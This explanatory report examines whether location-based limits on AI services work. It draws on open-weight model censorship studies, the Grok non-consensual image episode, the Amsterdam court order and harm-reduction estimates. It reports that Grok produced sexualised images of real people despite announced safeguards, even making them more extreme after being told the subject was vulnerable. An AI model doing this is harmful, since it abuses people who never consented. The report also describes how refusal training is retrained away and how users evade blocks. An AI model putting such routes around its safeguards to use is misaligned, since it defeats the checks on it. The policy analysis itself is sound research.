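A developer could instead train the model to refuse, so that every copy does, but anyone who has a copy can train it further. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Ansari found that further training removes the controls inside a model, though a host's own controls can survive it. Only one person has to do the retraining, because everyone else can download the result.

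Sometimes a downloadable model has few safeguards to remove. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Unless someone retrains it, a downloaded model can still follow one country's rules when it is used in another. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions on each of 96 topics that are sensitive in China to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer favourable to China. On 66 of the topics, R1 censored all 30 answers.

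The researchers also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. They then translated the prompts and tested them on related models.

| Model | Language | Share of the prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, hosted by Microsoft | English | 13.4% |
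| Six smaller models DeepSeek derived from R1 | English | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1-1776, retrained by the American company Perplexity | English | 0% |

The researchers chose the prompts because R1 had censored them, so these percentages would be much too high for ordinary questions about China. Microsoft's servers produced V3's answers, so DeepSeek's own filters can't explain the censorship, which almost certainly came from the weights. Perplexity's result shows that a company with the weights can remove such a rule.

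In the English set, 97% of R1's censored answers were stock recitations, and only 3% were refusals. A student in Brazil who asks about Taiwan may therefore get the Chinese government's position without any sign that a rule shaped the answer.

DeepSeek's hosted service has a further layer of control. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used DeepSeek's own API to test R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. For some, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Such errors come from the software around the model, so they aren't part of what users download. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared several companies' models and found these errors only from DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, while every model sometimes refused in its own words.

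The hosted layer can also interfere with work that has nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on questions about company reports. Only 18 refusals remained in the final data, out of 23,736 attempts. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. But another model, Kimi K2.6, refused 20 questions when the researchers used its "native route", which appears to mean its developer's own service. Six of those were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Since the final count is only 18, the researchers presumably got some of these answers another way.

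*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models requests about political activity that were identical except for the setting, which was China, another country or an invented one. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful activity in support of the government. The experiments couldn't separate the effects of the service from those of the weights, but the gap also appeared among open-weight models.

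How far such rules reach depends partly on the language of the prompt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one CAISI dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. Someone in Vancouver who asks a question in Chinese may therefore get an answer shaped more by Beijing's rules than someone in Shanghai who asks the same model the same question in English.

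Other governments could get their own rules built in with fairly little training data. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, a small model trained on it censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. But it also censored more questions on other Chinese topics, so a rule trained in this way may cover more than intended.

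### How long a block withholds a capability

A block on hosted models withholds a new capability only until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

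Open models take longer to catch up in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Earlier that year, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model had similar abilities.

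Estimates of the gap also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

Suppose every closed provider blocks a new capability in one country from 1 January. By Raschka's figure, people there could get it from an open model by early April if they had access to enough computing power. For a cybersecurity capability, Epoch's figure suggests July or August. They would wait longer for a model that could run on a good home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

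The value of the delay depends on how people use it. AISI treats it as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival also gains a lasting advantage, because closed models keep improving and the block always withholds the latest few months of progress.

The delay barely helps Illinois, because the state is trying to restrict an old capability. In 2023, chatbots could already hold a plausible conversation about panic attacks, and open models caught up with those chatbots long ago. The man in Chicago can already download a model that does this.

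### The companies still in between

Even so, most people will probably never run a powerful model themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Even CAISI, which tests models for the US government, used chips in the cloud to evaluate DeepSeek V4. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the previous version, Kimi K3, because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

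Anyone without that much hardware needs a host, and a state can regulate hosts. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. These proposals were mainly about the small number of large customers who train models. People who only use models send huge numbers of small requests, and checking each one would intrude on private conversations. A location check on the customer's account would be less intrusive and might be enough for a rule like Illinois's.

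Governments can also apply rules through app stores and model repositories. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes how local law affects which apps are available in each country, and notes that China's app stores carry only a few government-approved VPNs. A government could similarly ask a store to remove an app that runs unrestricted models on a phone. Repositories can also restrict downloads by location, as Hugging Face does for Llama in the EU, though that restriction enforces Meta's licence rather than a regulator's rule.

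These measures would mostly affect people who want convenience, so they suit a rule about therapy. If the main hosts and app stores applied the Illinois ban, it would probably reach far more people than the few who would avoid it by setting up a model at home. Rules against cyberattacks are harder to enforce this way because the people they most need to stop are skilled and may be able to pay for their own servers. These people need to download the file only once, and no host or app store will see what they do with it.

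## What happened when Grok's restriction depended on location?

Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, xAI can refuse any request that Grok receives. In January 2026, after users had used Grok to undress large numbers of people in photographs, the company introduced restrictions that partly depended on the user's location. Reporters and campaigners tested these restrictions over the next two months, and then a Dutch court ruled on them.

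### From launch to paywall

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people on X, his social network, could ask Grok to edit images that others had posted there. According to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images despite new* (Desmarais, 2026), Grok's image generator had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content since the summer. Now a user could reply to a stranger's holiday photo and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the edited image publicly.

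The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed a sample of the images and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised ones in the eleven days to 8 January, including 23,338 that appeared to show children, as quoted in the Dutch judgment, Amsterdam District Court (2026). That is roughly 11,000 sexualised images an hour, with one that appeared to show a child about every 41 seconds. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that at the peak people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others without consent. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest a similar scale.

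The number for children is an estimate from a sample, so it is less exact than it looks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That description goes further than the estimate, because a sexualised picture of someone who looks young may not meet the legal definition.

On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which it later said would make it possible to hold abusers accountable. But the standalone Grok app still let anyone generate images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Ajder, an expert who spoke to Fortune (2026), doubted that payment would deter many people, saying "a month's subscription is not a robust solution".

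### The announcement of 14 January

By mid-January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California had opened an investigation. Late on 14 January, X posted a statement describing two restrictions that are easy to confuse.

One restriction would stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing. It applied everywhere and to everyone, including subscribers. The other was a location block. xAI would stop people from generating such images in places where they are illegal, but it didn't name those places.

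Suppose a user in Texas wants a picture of a colleague in a bikini. If he asks the Grok account in a reply on X, the worldwide restriction on that account should stop him. If he uses the Grok app instead, that restriction doesn't apply, and a location block can stop him only if xAI has decided that Texas law forbids the image.

That decision is harder than it sounds. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, said that sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime there, even if AI had made the image. Creating or requesting such an image became unlawful only on 6 February. A location block that stopped only what British law prohibited might therefore have let someone in Britain create one on 14 January. It's also unclear whether every picture of a person in a bikini counts as an intimate image.

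### What the testers found

*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the Associated Press tried Grok the next morning. Reuters ran a larger experiment, and the Irish Examiner published its report in full as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The Dutch judgment describes tests by the Guardian and by Offlimits, an Amsterdam foundation that works against online sexual abuse. It also describes the companies' reply to Offlimits.

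| Tester and date | Where the tester was | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 15 January | California, for the bikini images | "Edit image" button on X, Grok website, Grok app | Free users could still edit images, and Grok made pictures of people in bikinis |
| The Guardian, published 16 January | Not stated | Grok, with the results posted on X | Videos of real women stripping to bikinis |
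| Reuters, 14–16 January | US and UK | Grok chatbot | Sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts |
| Reuters, 27–28 January | US and UK | Grok chatbot | Sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts |
| Offlimits, 9 March | Not stated | Grok, free and paid accounts | Video of a real man undressing |
| xAI and X, March | Not stated | Grok inside X | Refused Offlimits' prompts |

Most of these results arose because the restriction covered some products and not others. The clearest example is the "Edit image" button, which appeared beside pictures on X but, according to the judgment, sent users to the Grok app or website. A "Share on X" button there let them post the finished picture back to X. A user whom the Grok account had refused could therefore make the same image there and post it to the same audience. The Associated Press tested within hours of the announcement, so xAI may not have finished making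 the change, but later testers also found gaps.

Reuters found a similar split. Grok's public account was producing far fewer sexualised pictures than before, which matters because most of the humiliation spread through public posts, but the chatbot still produced them. Nine reporters gave it fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, with invented stories about the people in them. In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first batch, they had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade someone. When a reporter in London asked for pictures of a shy male colleague in a bikini, then added that the man had been abused as a child, Grok made the pictures more extreme.

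ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI can't easily argue that the technology of the time made refusing them impossible. When Grok failed to produce an image, it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it returned an error, gave no answer, or drew somebody else. Its success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two batches, but with so few prompts the drop may be due to chance.

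These results don't show that xAI misjudged where its users were. The California result looks like a failed location block only if California was on xAI's list, and nobody outside the company knew what was on it. The London result is also ambiguous, because Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and xAI may have thought that a bikini picture was lawful in Britain that month. The company might well have been wrong, since a lawyer consulted by Reuters said that people who create sexualised images without consent can face prosecution in Britain. But that would have been a mistake about the law rather than about the user's location.

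None of these testers checked the location block itself, which would require sending the same request through the same product from a country on the list and from one off it. People may well have used VPNs to get around the block, as they have with other AI services, but they hardly needed to when another Grok product would fulfil the request.

### A worldwide rule that also failed

In a letter of 6 March, however, lawyers for xAI and X said that strict safeguards against pictures of real people in revealing clothing had applied "globally, including in the Netherlands" since at least 20 January. If so, the part of the restriction that depended on location lasted about a week before a worldwide rule replaced it.

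Reuters ran its second batch of prompts a week after that date, and two-thirds of them worked. The letter listed the feature inside X, the Grok website and the Grok account, but not the standalone app. The reporters may have been using the app, in which case their results and the letter could both be accurate. It's also possible that the safeguards often failed.

Offlimits' test supports the second explanation, though not conclusively. On 9 March, the foundation uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked Grok for a video of him undressing slowly. Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed. That same day, the companies' lawyers wrote that they could not verify Offlimits' claims without details of the account, the tool and the exact prompts. When the companies later repeated the prompts, the feature inside X refused. The results may differ because chatbots can answer the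 same request differently each time, or because the companies tested a different product from Offlimits. In either case, even when a rule applies everywhere, Grok has to recognise that a request is forbidden in order to enforce it.

Desmarais also reports that a think tank found in mid-January that an overwhelming majority of the content it analysed from Grok users showed nudity or sexual activity. This suggests that people used Grok heavily for explicit material after the announcement. It is weaker evidence of abuse, because a product with an adult mode would produce many explicit pictures even if nobody uploaded a photograph of a real person.

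### The wrong person's location

The location block checked only the user's country, so it would have failed to protect many victims even if xAI had located every user correctly and covered every product. A user in a country that allows these pictures could upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht and post the result on X, where her colleagues could see it.

National blocks on Grok had the same limit. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily cut off the whole service, which avoided the problem of restrictions that covered some Grok products but not others. While Indonesia's block lasted, people there couldn't use Grok, but a user in California could still use it to edit a photograph of an Indonesian.

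The Dutch case was partly about such victims. Offlimits wrote to xAI and X on 4 February, got no reply at first, and sued on 24 February because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 26 March, issuing what the same article calls the first binding European injunction against an AI image generator over such content. These were summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent orders, so the judge decided what was sufficiently plausible without a full trial.

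The judge first had to explain why a Dutch court could give orders to American companies. For pictures of real people, the judge relied mostly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Turning someone's photograph into a new image means processing that person's data, and the regulation allows a case in the country where the person lives. xAI's own European privacy policy named the company as responsible for the data of people in the Netherlands. A picture of an invented child involves nobody's data, so for those images the judge relied on the Dutch law of wrongful acts.

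xAI and X argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge held that this didn't matter for an injunction. xAI controls what the image generator can do, which makes it the right party to prevent unlawful pictures whether or not it is liable for them.

The companies' account of their safeguards also weakened their case. They said it was impossible to generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because such prompts are forbidden. The judge also did not understand why the January measures apparently did not extend to the standalone app. The judge found it enough that Offlimits had shown reasonable doubt about the safeguards.

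### Did the court order a worldwide stop?

The order applies one test of location to images that undress real people and another to child sexual abuse material. It forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images that undress people without their express consent, "insofar as this concerns persons resident in the Netherlands". This ban applies wherever the user is. For child sexual abuse material, which may show nobody real, the order forbids xAI to make, distribute or offer the images in the Netherlands. The summary at the head of the Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), sets out both limits.

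X Corp., the American company that runs X outside Europe, offers no service in the Netherlands. The judge still applied the rule on Dutch residents to it, because if X Corp. helps to spread an undressed picture of a Dutch resident abroad, the harm occurs in the Netherlands. The court therefore barred X Corp. from offering Grok on X for as long as Grok breaks that rule. It refused to do the same over pictures of invented people, because a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over what X Corp. does with those pictures outside the country.

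Offlimits had asked for a ban that applied "in any event" to Dutch residents, which left room for a wider one. The judge granted the ban for those residents and dismissed the rest of the request. Offlimits (2026) announced a broader result, arguing that because Grok does not check where victims live, xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, but the court did not say this.

Offlimits' argument is mostly right, though, as a prediction about what xAI would have to do. Blocking users with Dutch addresses would not be enough, because a man in Texas could still use Grok to undress a woman in Utrecht. To exempt only people outside the Netherlands, xAI would have to work out who was in each photograph and where they lived, which a photograph doesn't normally show. Doing so would also seriously invade people's privacy. It would be far simpler to stop Grok from undressing strangers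 altogether. But the order covers only images made without express consent, so xAI could keep the function for people who prove that they agreed, such as adults editing their own photographs.

xAI must pay €100,000 for each day, or part of a day, on which it breaks the order, up to €10 million. The penalty also applies if xAI fails to tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The court set the same daily amount and cap separately for X Corp. and X's Irish company, so the three could owe at most €30 million together. Offlimits mentions only a single cap of €10 million, as does Golunova (2026) in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*.

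A company would owe the same penalty for a day with one unlawful image as for a day with ten thousand. Each cap is reached after a hundred days, so a company that still hadn't complied by then would owe nothing more under this judgment, and Offlimits would presumably have to go back to court for a new penalty.

The order took effect immediately. There seem to be no public reports of an appeal or of Offlimits collecting any money. That could mean xAI complied, or that nobody has proved a breach. To prove one, Offlimits would need to show that Grok had generated an undressed picture of someone who lives in the Netherlands and had not consented. It is well placed to do so with help from volunteers or victims, but a picture that stays in a private chat may never be noticed.

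### Regulators and new laws

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January and soon found that British law, much like xAI's restriction, applied unevenly across products. The Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with each other. It generally doesn't apply when a chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with the chatbot's other users. On 3 February, Ofcom said it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The same day, Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into both X and xAI.

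Ofcom also planned its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Such tests could show what someone in Britain was able to do, but Ofcom's October update includes no results from them on undressed images. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator did find that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. That problem had little to do with Grok. In October, nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and had still not issued provisional findings. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

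In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after it had produced sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). Such safeguards would help her more than a block on British users if the next person to try to make such images lives abroad.

The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok on 8 January and opened an investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material "a low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system and belonged in the reports either way,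 though X might answer that it is a separate product. The Commission had not reached a decision as of early December 2026.

In the United States, a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August forbids software developers and website operators to let users create realistic images of an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. In October, an appeals court blocked the law in a case brought by xAI, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). If a company restricts its software only where such images are illegal, it can therefore help narrow the restriction by challenging the law, without changing the software.

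The EU added a ban on "nudification" tools to its AI Act through a regulation it published in July, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools in one* (2026) reported. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the existing one against X. But the new ban addresses one weakness in the British rules, because it applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a social network. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the version negotiators agreed in May bars companies from putting a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make such images, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures against them.

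That wording applies based on where a company offers the system. xAI could probably comply by offering a safer Grok in Europe and a looser one in Texas, but the woman in Utrecht would still need the Amsterdam order.

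## Which harms can a location block contain?

A location block works best when the user is also the victim, as the man in Chicago would be if a chatbot gave him bad advice. It protects the woman in Utrecht much less, because her abuser may be in Texas.

### Who is hurt, and where

Some harms fall on the user. A chatbot may show sexual material to a child or encourage someone to self-harm. A state can protect its residents from most of these harms by controlling what services show to people inside its borders.

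Other harms, such as defamation and fake intimate images, fall on an identifiable person who may live far from the user. Defamation is probably the easier of the two to contain. If a chatbot falsely tells people that a lawyer in Munich stole from clients, most of the damage comes from readers in or near Munich, and a German block would cover them. But that block would not stop someone in Texas from making a fake nude of the same lawyer and sending it to Munich as an ordinary file, which people can view without the chatbot.

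Cyberattacks and weapons can hurt people in any country. A person who uses a model to write malicious software in one country can attack a hospital in another, and neither the hospital nor its government can influence which rules that model follows.

### A rough calculation

The share of AI-related harm to a country's residents that a local rule prevents is:

share prevented = r × c × (1 − e) × (1 − d)

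- r is the share of that harm that comes from use inside the country of services the rule covers.
- c is the share of such use that the provider correctly locates and restricts.
- e is the share of restricted use that evades the block.
- d is the share of what remains that moves to an equally harmful service.

The values below are illustrative. Nobody has measured all four for any AI rule.

| | Self-harm advice | Intimate images | Cyberattacks |
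|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| e | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| d | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm prevented | 61% | 12% | 0.5% |

In an example with 100 units of harm from self-harm advice, 95 come from people in the country using services the rule covers, and the provider restricts about 90 of those. Evasion lowers the harm prevented to 77 units. Displacement causes the largest reduction, to 61, because a fifth of blocked users move to an equally harmful chatbot. If half of them moved, the rule would prevent only 38% of the harm.

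For intimate images, r and d matter equally because each halves the result. Even if nobody switched to another tool, the rule would prevent only 24% of the harm. The cyberattack result depends almost entirely on r. The rule reaches the source of only 2% of the harm, so it couldn't prevent more than 2% even if location checks were perfect and nobody evaded them or switched tools.

Each share has to be a share of what is left after the previous step. For example, the evasion rate among all of a chatbot's users may be a poor estimate of the rate among people whose requests the rule restricts.

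### Self-harm and the British suicide forum

The closest real test of a block against self-harm content involves a forum rather than a chatbot. Campaigners link the forum, whose provider is based in the United States, to more than 130 deaths in Britain. According to Ofcom (2026), the provider first claimed that British law didn't apply to it, then blocked British IP addresses from two of the forum's web addresses in July 2025. Blocked visitors saw a page that promoted ways to get round the block, until Ofcom intervened. In November, the charity Samaritans found a third copy of the site that opened in Britain without a VPN.

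Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 in May 2026. Registered users in Britain could still log in without a VPN, and the provider closed this gap only afterwards, according to Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026). So c was probably well below 0.95 for much of the block's first year, and the provider's attitude was more of an obstacle than the technology. The provider may also have raised e by promoting workarounds.

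In July 2026, Ofcom said the block now stopped the "vast majority" of British users who don't use a VPN. This is good evidence that c can be high when a regulator keeps checking. It doesn't give a value for e, because it excludes VPN users.

Research on bridge barriers gives a rough idea of displacement. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* cites findings that barriers were associated with an 86% fall in suicides by jumping at the protected sites, a 44% rise at other sites, and a net fall of 28%. These figures are consistent if about 55 of every 100 deaths had occurred at the protected sites. In that case, the barriers prevented about 48 deaths there and about 20 more occurred elsewhere, so d is roughly 0.41. With that value, the self-harm rule in the table would prevent 45% of the harm instead of 61%.

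The evidence on displacement is less settled than those figures suggest. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reports another analysis, of seven studies, that found no statistically significant rise in suicides at other sites. However, its central estimate was a 46% rise, and the plausible range, from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, is too wide to rule out displacement.

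A chatbot user can also switch services without leaving the room, which would make d higher than for bridges. But a state can put every popular chatbot under the same rule, whereas it can't put a barrier on every high place.

### Intimate images: partners and strangers

Most people who suffer image-based abuse know the person responsible. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Almost half of the victims said the perpetrator was a current or former partner. Partners usually live in the same country, so r could be well above the 0.5 in the table. If r were 0.8, the rule would prevent 19% of the harm.

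By contrast, 62.1% of the 19,468 reports that Australia's regulator, eSafety, received between August 2018 and June 2023 concerned sexual extortion, in which someone uses an intimate image for blackmail. The blackmailers are overseas "in many cases", according to eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion*. People threatened by a stranger may be more likely to approach a regulator, whereas the most common response in the survey by Umbach and colleagues was to confront the perpetrator. The survey is therefore the better guide to how common each kind of abuse is, though its figures on perpetrators cover genuine photographs as well as fakes.

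AI may increase the share of abusers who are strangers to their targets, because a user needs only a public photograph. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok produced an image, and confirmed that in 1,526 of these a user asked for and received a sexualised picture of a real person. In 57 of the 1,526, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. About 24% of the targets were celebrities, whose abusers could be in any country. About 25% were content creators and 23% were private individuals. These shares are rough, because the model used to sort targets by public role matched the researchers' labels only 52% of the time.

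All of this happened after the date when, according to xAI's lawyers, strict safeguards took effect worldwide. The study doesn't show what share of forbidden requests Grok refused, so we can't use it to estimate c, but it helps explain why c might be low even when a provider knows exactly where the user is. Users often asked for several small changes, such as a more transparent fabric or a different pose. Some uploaded a picture of a costume and asked Grok to put it on the person in another photograph. A filter designed to catch requests to undress someone could easily miss these.

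The best evidence on displacement comes from sites where people share deepfake pornography. In April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites, announced that it was closing because a service provider had dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared deepfake activity on three other forums with activity in other kinds of pornography on the same forums. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the level expected without the two events.

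Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much activity the closure of MrDeepfakes removed. If the closure removed 100 posts a day and the other forums gained 30, the total still fell by 70. Activity on one of the forums had also started to rise before the bill passed, so the closure can't explain all of the increase there. The results show that d is above zero, but not whether it is closer to 0.3 or 0.9.

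People who want to make such images have many alternatives to a hosted chatbot. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate particular people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. People who already use these models lower r, because the rule never covered that use, while those who switch to them after a refusal raise d.

### Cybercrime and fraud: more local than the table assumes

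The value of 0.02 for cyberattacks looks too low for ordinary cybercrime. BKA's *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the German federal police's annual report, records 333,922 cases for 2025. In 126,034 of them, or 38%, the suspect acted from inside Germany. If r were 0.38 and the other values stayed the same, a German rule would prevent about 9% of the harm.

The true domestic share of recorded cases could be higher than 38%. The other 207,888 cases are officially foreign, but that category includes every case in which the police don't know where the suspect was, and the large majority are of this kind. Police solved only 2% of them. However, some domestic offenders don't use AI, and others run downloaded models that no provider can restrict, so their attacks don't count toward r.

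British fraud figures are similarly ambiguous. *The War on Fraud*, from the London security think tank RUSI, reports a City of London Police estimate that 75% of the fraud threat has an overseas element. An overseas element doesn't mean that the fraudster is abroad. *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026), from Britain's National Crime Agency, includes frauds in which criminals in Britain work with others overseas. A British rule might therefore reach somebody involved in more than a quarter of the frauds, though stopping one member of a group may not stop the fraud.

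### Why a few users can decide the result

All these police figures count cases, which vary widely in the harm they do. In 2025, German police received 1,041 reports of ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. That number equals about 0.3% of the year's recorded cybercrime. Among victims who paid, the average ransom was about $456,000. If ransomware gangs mostly work from abroad, the domestic share of the damage is well below the domestic share of the cases.

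Evasion needs the same correction:

e = harm done by users who evade ÷ harm done by all users the block restricts

The Grok study shows how much the estimated effect of a block can depend on whether evasion is measured by users or by cases. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, of whom 170 appeared more than once. They made up 20% of users but accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active users alone accounted for 20% of cases. Suppose the 170 all used a VPN to get past a local block and everyone else gave up. The evasion rate e would be 0.56 measured by cases, and the intimate-images rule would prevent about 9% of the harm. Measuring by users would put e at 0.20 and make the rule appear to prevent 16%.

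The number of cases is an imperfect measure of harm, since one fake nude of a pupil that spreads through a school may do more damage than fifty of a film star. The study also doesn't show that heavy users are more willing to use VPNs, though they probably are.

Fraud provides better evidence that the most harmful offenders adapt. The NCA's assessment says that the most damaging types, such as romance and investment fraud, make up a small proportion of all fraud and that organised groups commit most of them. Criminals also respond quickly to new controls. When banks began sending one-time passcodes to customers' phones, criminals built tools to trick customers into revealing them. A group that commits fraud for a living would probably treat getting around a location block as a minor expense.

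For weapons, the average may be a poor measure of how much harm a block prevents. If a block stops 99 of 100 people who want help with a biological weapon, e is 0.01 by headcount. But if the one who gets through is the only one capable of building the weapon, the harm-weighted value is 1.

### When small obstacles work

When people act on impulse, weighting by harm can instead make e lower than a count of users suggests, because the people at greatest risk may give up most easily. Someone in a crisis at two in the morning may not spend ten minutes setting up a VPN, and the crisis may pass.

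The best evidence that imperfect barriers can reduce harm comes from suicide prevention. Steeg and colleagues describe a high-quality review in which barriers cut deaths at the protected sites by about 91%. Even limits on the size of paracetamol packs, which a determined person can get around, seem to have helped. After Britain introduced them in 1998, hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies, though the evidence on deaths was mixed. However, Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews they examined as critically low in quality.

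Location blocks are closer to a partial barrier on a bridge than a complete one. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide*, studied four bridges where people could still jump after a barrier went up. Suicides fell by 63% on one bridge and 74% on another, but showed no clear change on the other two. One of those two had too few deaths to rule out a benefit.

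Design may explain much of the difference. The bridge with the 63% reduction had a raised fence with sensors that alerted a rescue team, while one of the unsuccessful measures was a row of low spikes meant for birds. Similarly, a block page that connects people to a crisis line might help more than one that only refuses access, and far more than one that explains how to get around the block.

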